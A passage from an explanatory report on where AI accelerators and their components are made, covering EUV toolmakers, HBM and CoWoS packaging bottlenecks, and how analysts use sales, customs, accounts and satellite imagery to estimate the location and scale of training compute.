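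ASML relies on suppliers that would be almost as hard to replace as ASML itself. Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source.

ASML sold 53 EUV machines in 2023 and 44 in 2024. It does not publish these sales by country, but the locations of the buyers' fabs are known. Lin cites a report that most of the machines go to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which puts them mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, with some at Intel's fab in Ireland. Japan has recently received a few. None has gone to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed the export. Memory makers also use EUV, so counting a country's machines overestimates how many processors it could make.

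Other steps need different machines, most of them American or Japanese. The shares in this table are Lin's and date from around 2021:

| Step | Leading makers | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Coating wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and developing them | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
| Depositing films with plasma | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | 91% |
| Depositing films in tube furnaces | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 84% |
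| Etching conducting layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | 84% |
| Etching insulating layers | Tokyo Electron (Japan), Lam Research (US) | 96% |

Fabs depend heavily on KLA of California for machines that inspect wafers for defects between steps. Lasertec of Japan makes the tools that check EUV masks with EUV light. A fab without good inspection tools can still process wafers, but its engineers take longer to find the cause of defects.

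Five companies hold 70 per cent of the market across all types of wafer-processing equipment, according to Akimitsu. Atradius' *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026) finds that the Netherlands exports the most chipmaking equipment by value, and that Japan, Singapore and the United States are the other major exporters. Singapore has no toolmaker of comparable size, but it is on the list because American toolmakers have factories there and customs officials record where a shipment starts.

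Some of these markets have more competition than others. Nikon of Japan competes with ASML in older deep ultraviolet scanners and has 9 per cent of sales of the most capable type. China's SMIC has used deep ultraviolet scanners to make 7 nm chips without EUV. In etching, the Chinese company AMEC has supplied machines for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines, though Lin says TSMC did not use them for the finest features.

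## Where memory is made and chips are assembled

Besides processor dies, an accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Most HBM comes from South Korea, and most advanced packaging is done in Taiwan. When TSMC's Arizona fab began making Blackwell wafers in October 2025, it had no advanced packaging plant nearby, so the wafers still had to go to Taiwan. An official who knows only where the processor fab is will miss the memory and packaging plants, where production can also stop.

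### How HBM is made

A memory maker starts with DRAM wafers much like those for a laptop's memory. It etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with copper to carry signals vertically through the silicon. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows and the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. After cutting the wafer into dies, it stacks them, usually eight or twelve high, on a base die that manages traffic to and from the processor. Tiny solder bumps join the layers, and resin fills the gaps. For HBM4, the newest generation, SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC, so its memory depends partly on the foundry that makes the processors.

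One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer is added successfully with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. A twelve-layer stack therefore works 89 per cent of the time when p is 99 per cent, but only 69 per cent of the time when p is 97 per cent.

HBM also takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A company that makes more HBM therefore has much less capacity left for phone and computer memory.

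### The three makers, and China's CXMT

Three companies make nearly all HBM. The revenue shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The 2026 shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

| Maker | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Where it makes HBM | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 50% | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Yongin, South Korea; Indiana (stacking and packaging) |
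| Samsung | 15% | 33% | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek (wafers), Cheonan (stacking), South Korea | More lines in Pyeongtaek and Cheonan |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | Hiroshima, Japan (wafers); Taichung, Taiwan (wafers and stacking) | Singapore (stacking); Idaho (wafers) |

Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, and Counterpoint expects it to lead the HBM market in 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). Buyers can switch between the three suppliers but have had no fourth. Micron is American, but its HBM comes from Japan and Taiwan, so the United States will have little HBM production until the new plants open.

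ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the most likely newcomer. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists two CXMT fabs in Hefei and one in Beijing, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month, with more under construction in Hefei and Shanghai. CXMT's share of total DRAM revenue rose from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to mid-2026, then slipped to 9 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer, and a shortage of HBM limits how many Ascend chips it can ship.

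CXMT has started to close the gap. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from late October 2026, cites two unnamed people who said CXMT would soon begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. They put its yield at 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One said the memory performed more like the older HBM3 in tests.

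The difference in skill may be smaller than those yields suggest. If they are for twelve-layer stacks and every loss came from stacking, CXMT stacks 87 to 90 per cent of layers correctly and SK Hynix 97 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would roughly double CXMT's output of good stacks. But some losses must occur in the DRAM wafers themselves, and CXMT has no EUV machines to make denser DRAM.

### CoWoS step by step

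TSMC's packaging method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, is named for the order of its steps. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers. Their wiring is coarser than a modern processor's, so older machines can print it. Before the wafer is cut, placement machines set tested processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposers, and heat melts the solder bumps that join them to the interposers.

TSMC then fills the gaps with resin and grinds the back of the wafer until the ends of its vertical copper connections appear. It adds larger bumps there and saws the wafer into modules. In the last stage, TSMC or a contractor mounts each module on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's board to connect to them. A metal lid or stiffening frame completes the package.

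Blackwell uses a variant called CoWoS-L, which replaces the single large interposer with small silicon bridges set in a layer of resin and copper wiring. This allows bigger packages but makes them harder to manufacture. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives yields of 95 to 99 per cent for the older version and assumes lower yields for CoWoS-L. A design change had largely fixed CoWoS-L's early problems by late 2024.

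TSMC does about 90 per cent of this kind of packaging, according to the market figure Akimitsu uses. That share gives a concentration index of 8,100, nearly twice his figure for HBM. TSMC's main packaging plants are in Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung and Tainan, all in western Taiwan, and it is expanding a large site in Chiayi.

Outside assemblers do much of the rest. ASE, based in Kaohsiung, is the world's largest contract packager, and its subsidiary SPIL has its main plants in and around Taichung. Amkor is an American company with large plants in South Korea. TSMC passes part of the on-substrate stage to these firms because that stage resembles ordinary packaging, and ASE and SPIL have been adding lines for the harder chip-on-wafer stage. The outside firms take on work when TSMC is short of capacity, but ASE and SPIL also do most of their advanced work in Taiwan.

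More packaging capacity is appearing elsewhere. Intel sells its own bridge-based method, EMIB, and has plants in New Mexico and Malaysia. Samsung packages processors with HBM in South Korea, and TSMC and Amkor both plan packaging plants in Arizona. As with foundries, a designer cannot simply send a current chip to one of these plants, because the package size, bump positions and heat flow all depend on the packaging method.

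### Finding the binding input

Every accelerator needs processor dies, HBM and packaging in fixed proportions, so output is limited by whichever runs out first, which economists call the binding input. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of these components Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

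Epoch AI's researchers begin with the number of chips of each type sold. Because a chip uses up its parts before it reaches a customer, they move the demand back by about ten weeks for processor wafers and eight for HBM and packaging. They add chips and parts that were still in stock, then apply each chip's bill of materials, the list of what goes into it:

processor wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

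CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package takes its dies and memory with it.

The calculation is for a million B300s, each with two large dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. The assumptions are 48 good dies per processor wafer, 15 packages per CoWoS wafer, a 90 per cent packaging yield and an HBM price of $12 a gigabyte. The supply column uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

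| Input | Needed for a million B300s | World supply per month | Months of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm processor wafers | 46,000 | 213,000 | 0.2 |
| CoWoS wafers | 74,000 | 66,000 | 1.1 |
| HBM | $3.8 billion | $3.7 billion | 1.0 |

These assumptions are too rough to show whether the order strains CoWoS or HBM supply more, but it clearly puts much less strain on the supply of processor wafers. The input that limits the whole industry is the one whose supply is smallest relative to the total needed for all chips in production.

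Epoch AI also has to estimate supply. For processor wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed price per wafer. At $20,000 a wafer, the $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue in the last quarter of 2025 implies about 400,000 wafers. For CoWoS, it relies on industry reports of TSMC's capacity. It estimates the size of the HBM market from the makers' revenue and market shares.

| Share of world supply used by the four designers | CoWoS | HBM |
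|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was therefore the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month during 2025. As Nvidia's customers moved to chips with far more memory than the H100's 80 gigabytes, HBM became the tightest input instead. The four designers spent about $31.5 billion on HBM in 2025, out of $52 billion on all components. Nvidia's share of world HBM supply rose from 46 to 69 per cent.

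The same designers used only about 7 per cent of advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together, so the low share does not mean that the rest was spare. The designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but CoWoS had almost no other buyers left to outbid. The third of HBM that the designers did not take in late 2024 was also in demand. Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December alone. To interpret any such table, it helps to know who bought the remainder and whether they would give it up for a higher price.

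### Where the estimates are weak

The chip counts come mostly from company revenue and assumed prices, so any error in them carries over to all three inputs. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI estimates it by drawing a straight line between reported year-end figures. The estimate leaves out what ASE, SPIL and Amkor can package on their own. Epoch AI also has no data on Google's and Amazon's stocks of unfinished chips, because the companies' manufacturing partners hold them.

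The estimates also depend on timing assumptions. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which assumes that processor wafers leave the fab 16 weeks before a chip ships, gives the four designers about 12 per cent of those wafers and over 90 per cent of CoWoS in 2025, compared with 10 and 87 per cent in the main estimate. Epoch AI's *FAQ* recommends trusting annual totals more than quarterly ones. Even for 2025 as a whole, about 5 per cent of the simulations produced the impossible result that HBM demand exceeded total supply.

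Outside figures mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's 187,000, but its 2025 figure for Google's supplier Broadcom, 96,000, is well above Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google. The checks are not fully independent, because SemiWiki supplied some of the capacity figures and some of the comparisons. The conclusion that the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory is still fairly safe, since the memory makers themselves reported selling out, but the exact quarter when it moved is less certain.

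### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025. By May 2026, according to CNAS, the tightest inputs were 3 nm processor wafers and memory, and packaging was "tight but easing". In 2024 and 2025 many AI companies had run short of electricity for their data centres before they ran short of chips, but now chip production was holding them back.

TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run near or above 100 per cent, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Google's newest TPU and Nvidia's Rubin both need 3 nm wafers, so chip designers that once took capacity from phone makers began to reach the lines' total capacity. TSMC also reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when they pay less, which makes them harder to outbid.

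Supply responds slowly to demand because a new fab takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new plants and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, after a glut left them with losses or idle machines. Memory makers have particular reason to be cautious about expanding, because repeated gluts cut their industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

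CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, and many of the executives it quotes were explaining to investors why they had not grown faster, so prices are better evidence. Renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, and some DRAM prices rose more than sixfold in 2025. Memory was still scarce that autumn. Counterpoint's figures, reported by IT之家, show DRAM shipments rising only about 4 per cent in the third quarter, while TrendForce's, reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), show revenue up 24.5 per cent. Counterpoint does not expect major new memory fabs to start production before 2028.

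HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, as ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reports. Conventional DRAM prices soared over the same period, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found the two selling at nearly the same price. Since HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, a maker can earn more from a wafer of conventional DRAM at that price. AI chip designers were therefore competing with all other memory buyers, and the shortage was probably of DRAM wafers in general. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027, which would lead makers to shift wafers back to HBM.

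The input that limits the industry as a whole may not be the one that limits a particular company. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer said the bottleneck was memory, and on the same day a Broadcom manager said it was TSMC's capacity. A company can secure its wafers and memory and still be short of packaging. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU output from 4 million to 3 million because CoWoS packaging was in short supply.

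### Final test and server assembly

Much of the final testing is done in Taiwan, at the packagers' own plants or at specialists such as King Yuan Electronics, which tests many of Nvidia's chips. The testing machines come mainly from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States. Any company with the money can buy them, but it also needs test programs and fixtures made for the particular chip. Testing close to the packaging plant also helps engineers find faults in the production line sooner.

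Server assembly is spread much more widely. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and several countries in South-East Asia. Foxconn and Wistron have been setting up plants in Houston and Fort Worth to build Nvidia's systems. Supermicro, an American competitor, assembles servers in California, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

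Assemblers can move because most of what they need is easy to buy. An assembly plant doesn't need a fab's ultra-clean rooms, though it does need enough power and cooling water to run complete racks before shipping them. Mistakes are easier to fix than in packaging, because workers can replace a faulty board or cable in minutes. Customers also have reason to want assembly nearby, since a full NVL72 rack weighs well over a tonne and import duties can depend on where the server was assembled.

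## How to count and locate training compute

No public register shows where the racks go after they leave the assembly plant. Analysts estimate their locations from chip sales, customs records, company accounts, and satellite images checked against permits. These sources measure different things, so the shares estimated from them often seem to conflict when they don't.

### Chip sales

Chip sales give the best estimate of the world total, because a few companies design nearly all accelerators and most of them report their revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million, drawing more than 10 gigawatts before overheads. In its counts of owners, laboratories and sites, Epoch AI compares chips by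 their 8-bit speed. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s on that basis, compared with 3.4 by TPP.

Quarterly sales have been doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from the roughly sixfold growth Epoch AI estimates for 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Sales figures don't show where a chip went or whether anyone has switched it on. Nvidia records the revenue on delivery, often to a server manufacturer, and the chip may then spend months in assembly, transit or storage. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and happened "within weeks" by the end of that year. If the usual delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.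 If it is two quarters, about 12 million were.

### Customs records

Customs records help to show which countries chips end up in. In principle, the chips that stay in a country equal its imports plus its own production, minus its exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports such a calculation from October 2026, which found that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China.

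Raw trade records need a lot of interpretation because customs codes do not separate AI accelerators from other goods. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* tracks the code for processors and controllers, which also covers chips for ordinary computers and household appliances. The largest importers in this category are Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea, which handle many chips bound for other destinations.

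American records have the opposite problem. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15 per cent of the world's chip production to cover what it uses. In 2023 the country reported chip imports of only $40 billion, or 3 per cent of the world total. Much of the gap is probably because a chip that arrives inside a server, phone or car is recorded as part of that product. Counting imported accelerators therefore requires tracking servers as well as chips, and estimating how many of the servers are for AI.

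Customs records also depend on honest declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Comparing both countries' records can reveal such gaps, but it misses shipments that neither country records correctly.

### Company accounts

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by dividing its sales estimates for each type of chip among the buyers. It draws on financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and surveys of large data centres, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

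Google owned the most compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of these were in TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the total, less than any one of the five American hyperscalers.

This method covers the few companies that matter most, and the estimates can be partly checked against their accounts. It does not show which country a company's chips are in or who is using them. Epoch AI's figure for China also excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

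### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI's researchers find candidate data centre sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. They then study satellite images and permits, and use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy.

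Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the machines that remove it are too big to hide easily. An analyst can count the fans and chillers, estimate how much heat they remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers inside draw.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began in October 2023. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because images showed coloured smears over some of its cooling fans. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a smear. In March 2026, water vapour rose from that building's cooling towers but not from those of a second building, which still had a crane over it.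 By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August, which brought the site to about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW.

The images don't show what chips are in the racks. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and it assumes that 76 per cent of the rack space is occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. If either is wrong, the compute estimate is wrong even if the power estimate is right.

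Permits and utility records also have gaps. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, cites a Memphis utility document showing that xAI's Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid in May 2025, with another 150 MW requested. But the site had started up the year before with the help of mobile gas generators, so counting only grid supply would have underestimated its power use.

Site surveys also cover only part of the total. The sites in Epoch AI's mid-2026 list that were running at the end of 2025 add up to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, just under a quarter of the estimated 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest were in smaller data centres or in places not yet surveyed.

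### Why the shares differ

A third set of shares comes from an older Epoch AI dataset of GPU clusters, groups of chips set up to work together.

| Evidence | What it counts | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records, 2022 to 2026 | Chips by country of arrival | 72% | About 10% |
| Company accounts, end of 2025 | Chips by owner | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% |
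| Known clusters, May 2025 | Performance of listed clusters by country | About 75% | 15% |

The 71 and 72 per cent figures are close by coincidence. The hyperscalers' 71 per cent includes chips they own in other countries and excludes chips in the United States that belong to anyone else, such as CoreWeave or xAI.

The two estimates of China's share, 5 and 10 per cent, differ mostly because they define it differently. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, to the ownership figure brings China's share to nearly 9 per cent. The two counts also end at different dates, so they are unlikely to match exactly.

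China's 15 per cent is its share of the clusters in the dataset, not of all clusters worldwide. The dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance, according to an estimate that Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology news site, attributes to Epoch AI. On those figures, the listed Chinese clusters made up only 1.5 to 3 per cent of the world total, and the American ones 7.5 to 15 per cent. These are minimums, compatible with any of the other shares in the table. The Federal Reserve (2026), which has used Epoch AI's cluster data in its own charts, also treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

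The customs figure is the best of the three for locating chips, while the ownership figure is more useful for identifying which companies a government would have to deal with. The cluster shares are now mainly of historical interest.

### The largest sites

All five of the largest known AI data centres are in the United States. The power figures and owners in this table come from Epoch AI's overview, and the users come from its list of sites. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

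| Data centre | State | IT power | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in 2026, makes coding software. Abilene ranks second in computing power, at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, although New Carlisle can draw more electricity. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

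The largest site is often overtaken. Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle became the largest in June 2025 with 300,000, and Meta's Prometheus was the largest in May 2026 with 760,000. Over this period the capacity of the largest site doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The world's installed stock tripled in 2025, so the largest site's capacity has grown only slightly faster than the total. At the end of 2025 the largest site held about 3 per cent of the computing power then in operation.

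Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which matches its figure of 1.11 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, last updated in August 2026. The overview's higher figure of 1.48 million probably includes later construction, and would make Horinger's share about 5.5 per cent. Horinger's share of power is much larger, as its 170 MW is 18 per cent of the 946 MW in Epoch AI's August figures for Colossus 2. An official who assumed that Horinger's chips were as power-efficient as Nvidia's would estimate its capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate.

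Horinger matters because it runs on Huawei's chips, but Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, is larger, at 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 according to Epoch AI's list. DayOne's site at Nusajaya in Malaysia was larger still, at 280,000. The list names neither the owner nor the user of those chips, so even a fairly good estimate of a site's size can leave it unclear who controls the site.

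### Which sites have trained frontier models

Developers rarely say where they trained a model, and most of what the public knows comes from their own statements. The clearest case is Colossus 1, which xAI named as the training site in its 2025 announcements of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2023 that GPT-4 was trained in the company's data centres west of Des Moines, Iowa.

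Other disclosures give the number of chips but no address. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and later announced a cluster of 100,000 for its frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. In its technical report on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that it trained the largest of them across several data centres, but did not name the sites.

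For most of the newest sites, the evidence links a building to a company but not to a particular model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user of New Carlisle because Amazon reportedly built it for Anthropic. That makes frontier training there likely, but Anthropic also needs chips to answer customers' requests (inference). Spinning cooling fans show that the chips are producing heat, but chips do that during both training and inference.

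### How much belongs to the frontier laboratories

The computing power available for training is much smaller than the world total. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five best-equipped AI laboratories owned or rented at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
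| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Company filings and satellite images |

The OpenAI figure is one of the better ones. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025, and a separate estimate based on its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate from power. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. In the memo, Anthropic has about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported cloud spending was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year,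 or paid less for its chips.

Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips among Google DeepMind, cloud customers and other work such as advertising. It estimates that DeepMind's share is between about a third and two-thirds. Meta also splits its chips, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users need large numbers of GPUs.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were running in total, and the five had 38 per cent of them. If it takes two quarters, their share rises to about half, though the longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI itself concluded in May 2026 that the five probably had less than half, and estimated OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent.

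Only part of this smaller total is for training. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 computing budget on research and development, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, and the rest on serving users. Nobody has published that split for all five laboratories, but if the other four divided their budgets the same way, the five together had about 3 million H100-equivalents for research and development, roughly a fifth of the operating total. The final training of released models uses less than that, because research and development also includes experiments and abandoned runs.

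These proportions could change within a few years. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept up that pace while the world's stock tripled annually, their joint share would rise from 20 per cent to about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI offers this scenario as an illustration, since the chip industry may not be able to supply such growth.

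### From megawatts to a training run

Colossus 2 is a good worked example because Epoch AI's August 2026 entry gives its IT power (946 MW) and its chip types (Nvidia's B200 and B300). The aim is to estimate the largest training run the site could complete in 90 days.

The calculation starts with the power per GPU. Epoch AI's figures for common Blackwell servers are 1,833 watts per GPU for the older model and 1,944 for the newer one. Other computing equipment adds about 14 per cent, with a likely range of 0 to 35 per cent, which brings the average for the two models to about 2.15 kilowatts per GPU. Dividing 946 MW by that number gives 440,000 GPUs. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, the site has 1.11 million H100-equivalents. This agrees with Epoch AI's own figure, but it only checks the arithmetic, because both estimates use the same assumptions.

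As with a single H100, compute over 90 days is the number of H100-equivalents multiplied by 989.4 trillion operations a second, by 7.776 million seconds, and by utilisation. Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve. The low and high columns below assume a 20 per cent error in the site's power and utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, and the middle column assumes utilisation of 40 per cent. Epoch AI does not model utilisation, so all three percentages for it are assumptions.

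| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 757 MW | 946 MW | 1,135 MW |
| Power per GPU | 2.55 kW | 2.15 kW | 1.89 kW |
| GPUs | 297,000 | 440,000 | 601,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.75 million | 1.11 million | 1.52 million |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| FLOP in 90 days | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |

The outer columns overstate the likely error because they combine all three errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more realistic range is 2.3 to 4.7 × 10²⁷. The central value is about seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

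Utilisation contributes more to this range than either other input, and an outside observer has almost no way to measure it. Better satellite images would narrow the estimate of power but leave most of the uncertainty. The result also assumes 16-bit arithmetic and a single run that occupies every chip for the whole period. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic, so its own runs there are probably smaller.

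### Common mistakes

Counting planned capacity as built can greatly overstate how much compute exists. The cluster dataset lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with a very rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030. That equals all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, is not due to reach its planned 2,263 MW until 2028.

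Owners also announce capacity before it is available. Elon Musk said in early 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 MW of cooling at the time. The site came close to a gigawatt by August.

Another mistake is to assume that a data centre's owner is its user. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Even Google, which owns more AI computing power than any other company, has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Adding the chips some companies own to the chips others rent from them counts the rented chips twice.

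Power figures are also easy to misread, because cooling and electrical losses can make a data centre's total consumption 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power. OpenAI did not specify whether its 1.9 gigawatts referred to IT power or total consumption. Epoch AI thinks IT power is much more likely, which would mean OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the figure was total consumption, OpenAI had just over 1 million.

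Finally, chips run below their rated speed during training. At their rated 16-bit speed, the 1.11 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could in theory perform 8.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, two and a half times the central estimate above. Anyone who compares that figure with the operations a developer reports for an actual training run will greatly overestimate the size of the models the site can train.

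## Copying production or hosting it abroad: costs and reasons

Most frontier accelerators come from western Taiwan, and most end up in the United States. Companies can spread production beyond these places in two ways. Replication means making the same thing elsewhere from a copied design, recipe or file. Hosting means another country takes in a costly operation and supplies subsidy, power, land or customers, while the owner keeps running it. The two often go together. When TSMC builds a fab in Arizona, for example, it copies a recipe from Taiwan, and the United States, as host, pays part of the cost.

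### What copies cheaply and what does not

A trained model is the cheapest part of the chain to copy. The weights of Meta's Llama 3 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer them in 11 minutes. Meta needed 16,000 H100s to train the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can use it without repeating the training. Running the copy still takes hardware. The 16-bit weights don't fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s, so the user needs a second server or has to round the weights to 8 bits.

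Chip design files are just as easy to send abroad, but each layout works only with the process its engineers designed it for. A fab's written recipe is not enough to reproduce its process. The recipe sets temperatures, gas flows and timings for hundreds of steps, and engineers find the right values by running wafers through particular machines. The same settings can give a different result on another maker's machine or with another supplier's chemicals. Intel long dealt with this through a policy called Copy Exactly, under which each new fab duplicated the first, including details that seemed irrelevant.

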